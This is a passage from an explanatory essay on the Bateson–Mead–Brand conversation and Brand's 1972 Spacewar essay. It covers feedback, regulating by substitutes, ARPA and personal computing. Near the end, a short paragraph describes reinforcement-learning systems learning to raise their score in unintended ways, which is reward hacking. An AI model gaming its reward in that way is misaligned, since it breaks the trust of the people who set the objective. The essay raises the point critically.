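Mead asked why the United States had so many runaways. Her example was petrol taxes that the government could spend only on roads. The tax builds roads, the roads bring more cars, the cars burn more petrol, and the petrol yields more tax. She called it "a perfect endless runaway". As with Richardson's countries, whether it is endless depends on the numbers, here how much new tax each dollar of road-building brings in, and Mead gave no figures. If every dollar eventually brought in fifty cents, the first dollar would lead to only one more dollar of building in total. But she was right that a law like this removes one obvious brake, because nobody can decide that there are enough roads and spend the money on something else.

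### Regulating by a substitute

Bateson answered Mead with a different worry, that Americans liked to use "the value one can catch hold of" in place of the one they really cared about. His example was catching gangsters for their tax returns. A prosecutor may put a murderer in prison this way, but the tax case reveals little about how the gang works, and a gangster with a careful accountant would not be caught this way.

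Brand objected that the body does the same thing and does it well. People breathe harder mainly because carbon dioxide builds up in their blood, even though what will kill them is lack of oxygen. "This is exactly the problem," said Bateson. He had once thought the rule was never to regulate by the lethal variable, because by the time oxygen is low enough to raise the alarm it may already be too late. (He overstated the physiology a little. The body does respond to low oxygen, but under ordinary conditions carbon dioxide does most of the work.)

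They didn't arrive at a general rule, but the breathing example suggests one. Carbon dioxide is a good substitute because the process that uses up oxygen also produces carbon dioxide, so one normally rises as the other falls, and the warning comes early. It misleads when something breaks that connection. Swimmers who breathe hard before a long dive get rid of carbon dioxide without storing much extra oxygen, and some of them pass out underwater before they feel a need for air. The gangster's accountant breaks the connection on purpose. Substitutes are therefore riskier with people, who can find out what the authorities measure and change only that.

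Mead had another reason for using substitutes. She thought it safer to promise a child a trip to the circus for eating spinach than to promise ice cream. If parents make food the reward, a child who wants a fight will refuse to eat properly. On this view, a substitute can be useful because it keeps the struggle for control away from what matters, in this case eating.

### The camera on the tripod

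The quarrel began when Bateson said he didn't like cameras on tripods, "just grinding". His research group on schizophrenia had used them, and he called the result disastrous. He thought a photographic record should be an art form, and Mead asked why the hell it should be.

Bateson and Mead had an unusual amount of experience to argue from, having taken about 25,000 photographs and 22,000 feet of film in Bali in the late 1930s. Mead still thought that nobody had matched Bateson's work there. She favored the tripod because other people could go back to the material and find what the photographer had missed. Marion Stranahan had noticed a limpness in the Balinese, and the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson had noticed something about the chest and its place in child development. Mead said they could see these things because the sequences were long enough, not because of what was in Bateson's head or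 how he pointed the camera.

Bateson replied that a camera records only one per cent of what happens anyway, and he wanted that one per cent "to tell". If Brand reached behind his back to scratch himself, Bateson would want to be over there at that moment. Mead answered that he would then miss Brand kicking the cat under the table. When she kept talking about photographers jumping around, Bateson burst out, "Nobody's talking about that, Margaret, for God's sake." He said that a camera on a tripod is dead and "sees nothing".

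Mead had the better argument here. A long, steady shot takes in things the photographer did not choose, which allow somebody else to discover that the photographer was looking in the wrong place. If observers are inside the circuit, as both of them had just insisted, they need that kind of correction all the more. Bateson was right that nobody can make a record without choosing, and a tripod only fixes the choice of where to stand. He also had a point about relevance, since re-examining the footage cannot recover what happened out of frame. He wanted sequences of about twenty seconds, and agreed when Mead told him this showed that he got bored easily.

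Mead's position also seems inconsistent with her complaint that the Macy mathematicians kept demanding longer runs of data. She would probably have answered that they wanted data to count things, while she wanted film to see patterns. Still, she had come to agree with them that a pattern is easier to trust when there is more material to check it against.

Bateson's and Mead's views were closer than they sounded. Both objected to psychiatrists who left a video camera in somebody's house and went home. Mead said that in Bali, Bateson had sometimes put one camera on a tripod while he used another, but Bateson remembered holding one and hanging the other around his neck.

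### Two later readings

In 2019 the former artificial intelligence researcher David Chapman posted an excerpt from the conversation on Twitter and said it showed how cognitive science and AI "went wrong in the '50s". He wrote that they had moved "from an interactionist approach to a mentalist one", that is, from looking for intelligence in a creature's interaction with its surroundings to looking for it in the head.

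Chapman had argued for the first approach in *Abstract Reasoning as Emergent from Concrete Activity*, a 1986 paper with Phil Agre. They proposed that most everyday activity needs no inner model of the world, because people can look at what is around them. Someone making breakfast only needs to see the cereal box in front of them, not keep track of it as a numbered object. They thought that planning and abstract thought were built later from the same parts, and that people resorted to them when routine broke down.

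Bateson would have liked much of this, and his example of a man with an axe fits it well. But he and Mead gave no account of the 1950s and did not mention artificial intelligence in the box passage. The date has some support elsewhere. According to the online essay *The Dartmouth Cut*, John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" partly to keep the new field separate from cybernetics.

A more serious difficulty is that "input-output" and "mentalist" mean different things. Strict behaviourists studied inputs and outputs but refused to discuss the mind. Bateson objected to cutting the loop, which a person can do with or without a theory of what goes on in the head. Chapman and Agre also intended their own proposal for computing hardware, so the fault they saw was not in computers themselves. Whether AI research went wrong depends on what it later achieved, so Bateson and Mead could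 not settle the question in 1976.

In an essay for *History of Anthropology Review* that borrows the conversation's title, Jamie Allen (2026) argues that Brand, Mead and Bateson shared an urge to diagram kinship and communication as relations. In Allen's account, this urge later developed into the way digital platforms collect data about people's social lives and store, compare and predict those relations.

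The transcript supports the first half of this. Bateson compares how Iatmul generations side with one another to a pair of flutes whose notes fit between each other's, and Mead wants records that other people can keep and re-examine. Neither proposes using such records to predict what individuals will do, and Bateson doubts that anyone could get more out of a film by going back to it. For the second half, Allen relies mainly on Brand's later career among the builders of online communities. Brand's career shows that people and ideas travelled together, but platforms also had a simpler motive for recording who talks to whom, because advertisers would pay for it.

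The anthropologist Samuel Gerald Collins, in *Agan, the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics* (2023), points to recent historical work on how anthropological thought helped form the digital world. This work makes Allen's suggestion worth pursuing, but establishing it would require evidence from the people who designed the platforms.

Allen is less reliable on who said what. The essay credits Bateson with Brand's line about the engineer being outside the box, and it places Mead's tripod outside the box with the engineers, although Mead had said that she was inside. It also links Bateson's idea of art to positive feedback, which he does not do in the conversation. Allen is better on the quarrel itself, and treats Mead's steady camera as a way to keep it possible to look again, which is very close to what Mead told Bateson: "The principal point is access."

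## What did Brand conclude about computers, and how much came from Bateson?

Brand concluded that computers would do the most good once ordinary people had their own and used them for things no institution had planned. He based this on Spacewar, a game young programmers had written for fun. His essay on it came out in December 1972, too early for the interviews with Bateson to have shaped it much, so any influence from Bateson would have come mainly through *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*.

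### The game and the tournament

Steve Russell was about 23 when he and a few friends at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote Spacewar in 1962. They had a small new computer, the PDP-1, but little of interest to show on its screen. In the game, two players each steer a spaceship, using buttons to turn, thrust and fire torpedoes, and try to blow up the other's ship. Copies reached other computer centres within weeks, and programmers there added their own features.

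Brand set up the October 1972 tournament himself at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in the hills above Palo Alto. *Rolling Stone* paid for beer and prizes, and about two dozen people squeezed into a dim room next to the laboratory's main computer. In this version, up to five ships fell towards a sun while mines orbited it. Players gained a point for each kill and for being the last ship left, and lost one for being killed. Bruce Baumgart, who worked on a robot vehicle by day, won the free-for-all.

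Most of the players were hackers, programmers who worked at night for love of it. The laboratory had posters against the Vietnam War on its walls and signs in Tolkien's elvish script on its doors. Brand noticed that the technicians rushed about although "nobody seems to be telling them where to scurry".

### What the game foretold

Brand called Spacewar a "flawless crystal ball" for computing and listed eight features in support. Two concern interaction, since the game responded at once and used moving pictures at a time when many computer users handed in a stack of punched cards and waited. Two more concern control, since players rewrote the program and it ran best on a computer nobody else was sharing. The other four concern purpose. Spacewar was a game, it was delightful, it served people's interests rather than the machine's, and it mainly put people in touch with each other.

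This was a very good forecast. Billions of people now carry computers with live graphics and use them largely to talk and to amuse themselves. Brand also guessed that the ARPA Net, which then linked some 20 computer centres, could put an end to newspapers and record shops in their existing form. He was less accurate in expecting users to write their own programs, which few did for decades. Standalone computers also did not fully replace shared ones, since much of a phone's computing now happens in somebody else's data centre.

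It is harder to accept that the game foreshadowed all this *because* nobody had planned it. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called for a close partnership between people and computers in 1960, two years before Spacewar. Doug Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute spent years building a system with a mouse, a screen and linked documents, and showed it to three thousand engineers in December 1968. Brand worked a video camera at that demonstration, according to Fred Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, so he had watched planners present much of the future that he later credited to hackers.

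Engelbart had also thought about the kind of failure that troubled Bateson. According to Turner, Engelbart had read that campaigns to grow more food exhausted the soil and campaigns against insects upset the ecology. He concluded that people needed better ways to manage information and control their organisations. Bateson told nearly the same story about DDT but came to distrust control.

Brand's reporting explains planning better than his slogans do. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), part of the Defense Department, paid for much of the work he admired. Alan Kay, a researcher at Xerox, told him that the agency found good people, gave them a lot of money and stepped back, then dropped them if they had done nothing good in three years. Kay credited it with 90 per cent of the good things in computer science. ARPA's plan left room for results nobody had specified and included a way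 to correct mistakes.

### Control and Spontaneity

Brand makes his political case in the essay's last part, "Control and Spontaneity". He argues that computers had been so big and expensive that only rich institutions owned them, and naturally developed them for bookkeeping, sorting and control. The machines helped in "keeping the lid on top-down organization", and their printouts looked like unchallengeable truth. But a computer given nonsense returns worse nonsense. A few "brilliantly stupid" computers could therefore wreak havoc, while a host of modest ones serving many private purposes could repair it.

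He supports this with loudspeakers, saying that twenty bad ones give better sound than one excellent one. If so, it is presumably because their faults differ and partly cancel. Suppose each speaker has an error of typical size *s*, and *r* measures how far any two speakers share their errors, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The average of *n* speakers then has a typical error of

*s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

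With twenty speakers and *r* = 0, this comes to 0.22*s*. With *r* = 0.5 it is 0.72*s*, and adding more speakers can never bring it below 0.71*s*. Brand's modest computers therefore have to be varied as well as numerous, since a million people running the same faulty program will all go wrong together. Brand seems to have seen this, because he praises "variant parallel systems".

Brand especially recommends using computers "to offset other computers". A tenants' group that used a computer to check a landlord's figures would be doing this, and the errors would shrink. But two firms that each buy a bigger computer because the other has one are in the same position as the countries in Richardson's arms race. Whether offsetting prevents escalation depends on what restrains the two sides, which Brand doesn't discuss.

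His fullest example of computing for political ends was Resource One, the San Francisco group that Pam Hart had helped start. It obtained a discarded machine that had cost $800,000 new and hoped to use it to connect the city's volunteer telephone switchboards and keep statistics for free clinics. A year later it was handling surveys and mailing lists, and had put a public terminal in a Berkeley record shop, where people used it to leave notices and poems. This was useful, but too little to show that small computers could repair the damage done by large ones. Brand also found Hart's group "rather stodgier" than some of the people funded by the government, so the most playful programmers were not necessarily the ones trying to give computers to the public.

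Later in the essay, Brand wrote that Americans suffered from "a subservience to Plan that amounts to panic". He said they believed that nothing unintended was supposed to happen, and when something did, they blamed their enemies or ignored it. He used Spacewar as proof that this attitude made them miss good things, because the game was not part of any grand scheme and gave administrators a headache.

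People do overlook what they were not looking for, but unplanned results can also be disasters, like the loss of the flowers on the South Downs. Brand therefore needs a further test to tell lucky accidents from disasters. He offers only delight, and people relying on it would not have noticed the harm done by DDT until late.

The players accepted control when they had it themselves. They wanted a game that nobody had ordered them to write, and they wanted its torpedoes to go exactly where they aimed them. Russell once added small random errors to the torpedoes' direction, range and speed to make them more realistic. "Everybody just hated it," he told Brand, and the change soon disappeared.

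### Robert Seidman's letter

Several readers of *Rolling Stone* objected that Brand had made ARPA look more innocent than it was. Robert Seidman of Syracuse, New York, wrote that much of the artificial intelligence research ARPA sponsored had gone, or would go, into the Pentagon's "Electronic Battlefield". Sensors would send images and sounds to a computer meant to distinguish Viet Cong fighters from water buffalo and peasant children, and then call in air strikes. Seidman expected the system to be used in the United States eventually.

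Brand printed the letter in the second epilog without answering it, and went straight on to the collection of computer games that a former ARPA official was building. On the next page, though, he admitted that he had treated ARPA "very gingerly" in the article because he was afraid it would cut off money for local projects, even as he told readers that power was passing to the people at the keyboards.

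Seidman was right about the general direction. The Air Force had been dropping sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail since the late 1960s and sending their signals to computers in Thailand that helped direct the bombing. The printed letter gives no evidence that artificial intelligence laboratories had contributed to this. But Brand reports, and complains, that a 1969 law required military-funded research to serve clearly military goals. So by his own account, ARPA's money now came with a military purpose.

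ARPA never complained about the article, but Xerox objected to its bad language, its photographs and its optimism about the company's projects. Turner adds that Xerox executives restricted press access for years to the laboratory Brand had praised as freewheeling.

### Softwar

Brand wrote "Softwar" in the autumn of 1971, as part of a position paper for the POINT foundation. He begins by assuming that people must love war, since they wage so much of it. Because they deny this, they go into wars as hypocrites and cannot see what they are doing. Meanwhile, their weapons have become too powerful for the planet.

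Brand's model is children's play, which is rough only up to a point and ends with everyone going home to supper. He proposes arenas where groups could settle real differences, with economic and political stakes. The fighting would be confined to one place to spare the uninterested, refereed so that somebody clearly won, and "cushioned" by rules on weapons that allowed plenty of contact but little permanent injury. He wrote that anyone who saw little difference between this and sport was getting the point.

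Sport works because the losers would rather keep playing than wreck the league. A government that loses a province in an arena may still have the army to take it back, and Brand doesn't say who would stop it. He also admits that some people will scorn the official arenas and find deadly ones of their own. Parts of the proposal are also reckless. Brand wonders whether a stable society might have to provide occasions for rape. His only condition is that everybody enter the arena voluntarily, which doesn't mean they consent to whatever happens inside.

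Well before he read *Steps*, Brand had come to believe that people could play at fighting instead of doing it, and he had been staging events with names like "World War IV" since 1967. Bateson would later tell him about a similar idea, calming bosses and workers by putting them on a cricket field. The Spacewar essay's claim that "Spacewar serves Earthpeace" therefore reflects Brand's own belief. His idea was also a plan, with walls and referees, although a year later he complained about subservience to plans.

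### What the dates allow

The magazine text settles part of the question about Bateson, because *Spacewar* (Brand, 1972) already contains "Control and Spontaneity" almost exactly as in the book, including the lid on top-down organisation, the havoc, the attack on Plan and all eight features. The online transcription is slightly suspect. It once uses "Shy", Brand's false name for Xerox's laboratory in the book, so the transcriber may have filled gaps from that version. But Turner separately quotes the closing lines on hackers and planners from the magazine.

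Brand explicitly linked his 1972 essay on computers to Bateson only after publishing it. The essay names five forefathers of computer science, including Wiener and McCulloch, but not Bateson. In the book's preface, Brand says that both halves of the book undermine conscious purpose. In the second epilog, he adds a "hunch" that his obsession with games has something to do with Bateson's notion of evolving ideas, since a game grows, reproduces and adapts to other life. By then he had spent a year talking to Bateson.

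*Steps* could still have influenced the original. The passage on Plan closely resembles Bateson's ideas about purpose, as does Brand's remark that the human mind runs on several tracks, "not all of them accessible", and can thrive on inconsistency.

Brand could also have learned this elsewhere. In *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*, Turner (2006) describes Brand's time in the New York art world of the early 1960s, where the composer John Cage was a leading figure. Cage taught that an artist's highest purpose was "to have no purpose at all", because this agreed with the way nature works. Turner also quotes a 1957 diary in which Brand, then 19, dreads becoming "a gear" in a Communist machine. At Stanford, the biologist Paul Ehrlich had taught Brand to see living things as parts of systems.

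The closest match to "Control and Spontaneity" is Brand's own *Whole Earth Catalog*. In its statement of purpose, which the blog post Tarnmoor's *WEC* reprints from 1969, Brand complains of the "gross defects" of power exercised from a distance by government and big business, welcomes a new "intimate, personal power", and promises tools to support it. Add computers to those tools and you have most of "Control and Spontaneity". Bateson may well have sharpened the paragraph about Plan, but Brand had worked out the politics three years earlier, and Turner notes that programmers had long been contrasting hackers with planners.

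### Machines that do what you tell them

Brand introduced the computer half of his book by claiming that machines "do only what you tell them" and that nobody can communicate with one by tone or gesture, as people do with each other. This is an odd way to introduce an essay that praises surprises. Bateson had given him a way to reconcile the claim with the surprises when he objected to drawing a line around the machine and calling its two ends input and output. The computer inside that line may do exactly what it is told, while the larger circuit of players, programmers and computer produces things nobody asked for. Brand does not make this argument, although it would have joined the halves of his book better than anything in the preface.

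It also matters who gives the computer its instructions. Kay told Brand about a program called "The Unknown Glitch", which started running at random times on an early computer, printed a challenge to catch it, and moved somewhere else in the memory. It did just what its author had told it to, but everybody else had lost control of it. Even in 1973, obedience also had another limit, because programs could learn. Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a checkers program that, by 1959, could learn to play better than he did.

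Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it earns higher scores, fits the idea of obedience even less well. People still tell the machine what to do in the sense that they choose the scoring, but the score is a substitute for what they want, and the system can learn to raise it in ways they never intended. Bateson had the same worry about catching gangsters for their tax returns.

### After the book

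In a review for one of his catalogs, which Tarnmoor also reprints, Brand later wrote that Bateson had "informed everything I've attempted since I read Steps in 1972". Taken literally, that includes the Spacewar essay. But Brand was recommending a book he loved, and the same review praises Bateson because he "kept a healthy distance from computers". Brand says he learned that paradox, mood and even ignorance could be studied rigorously.

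In Turner's account, Brand brought engineers and the counterculture together until 1972, left computers for Bateson's cybernetics in the mid-1970s, and returned to the computer industry in the early 1980s. *II Cybernetic Frontiers* fits this account badly, since it gives half its space to Bateson and half to computers. Brand did not leave computers completely afterwards either. In John Brockman's introduction to the Turner excerpt, he recalls that by 1975 *CoEvolution Quarterly* had a regular section called "personal computer".

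Turner also says that Brand and others drew on Bateson's picture of the world as an information system when they took up space colonies. If so, they dropped his warning, because people who build a colony in space have to plan its entire ecology.

Bruce Clarke, a scholar of literature and science, makes living things central to his account. In Gaian Systems' *CCI 1.1. Introduction to the Cybernetic Countercultures Intensive*, he points to a parenthesis in which Brand corrected "cybernetics" to "organic cybernetics", and reads it as an unintended declaration of what mattered most to Brand. The parenthesis is thin evidence by itself, but the magazine supports Clarke's reading. In 1975 Brand published an early article on the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life helps regulate the Earth's atmosphere, and a year later a long interview with the biologist Francisco Varela.

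Clarke also gives a good example of Bateson advising Brand. In 1975 Brand printed "Sagan's Conjecture", which says that a system loses order if a pulse of energy passing through it is stronger than its weakest bond. Bateson asked what happens in a family whose members trust one another when somebody says that one of them is a spy. The remark carries hardly any energy but can still break up the family.

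Historians of computing more often remember *II Cybernetic Frontiers* for the phrase "personal computer". In the second epilog, Brand mentions that Kay's group has "a working personal computer the size of a breadbox". The term had already appeared in print, although Brand told Brockman that Kay had coined it and credited Brand with printing it first. The *New York Times* reported the computer pioneer John Mauchly using it in 1962, Hewlett-Packard advertised a "personal computer" in 1968, and Kay put it in the title of a paper in 1972. Turner makes the sounder, more modest claim that Brand helped add the idea of changing people's lives to the word "personal", which had meant only that a machine was small enough for one person.

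Brand still likes things that are slightly out of hand. He told Reason's *Stewart Brand on Fixing Stuff, Modern Environmentalism, and the Nuclear Future* (2026) that there is always a place for what is "cheap, fast, and just barely in control". But in a 2018 essay, which he summarises on his website, he describes civilisation as six layers that change at different speeds and steady one another through corrective feedback. He finds civilisation's "surest health" in the contradictions between the layers. Feedback, levels, contradiction and health were Bateson's subjects, though Brand developed the layers from the architect Frank Duffy's observation that the parts of a building wear out at different rates.
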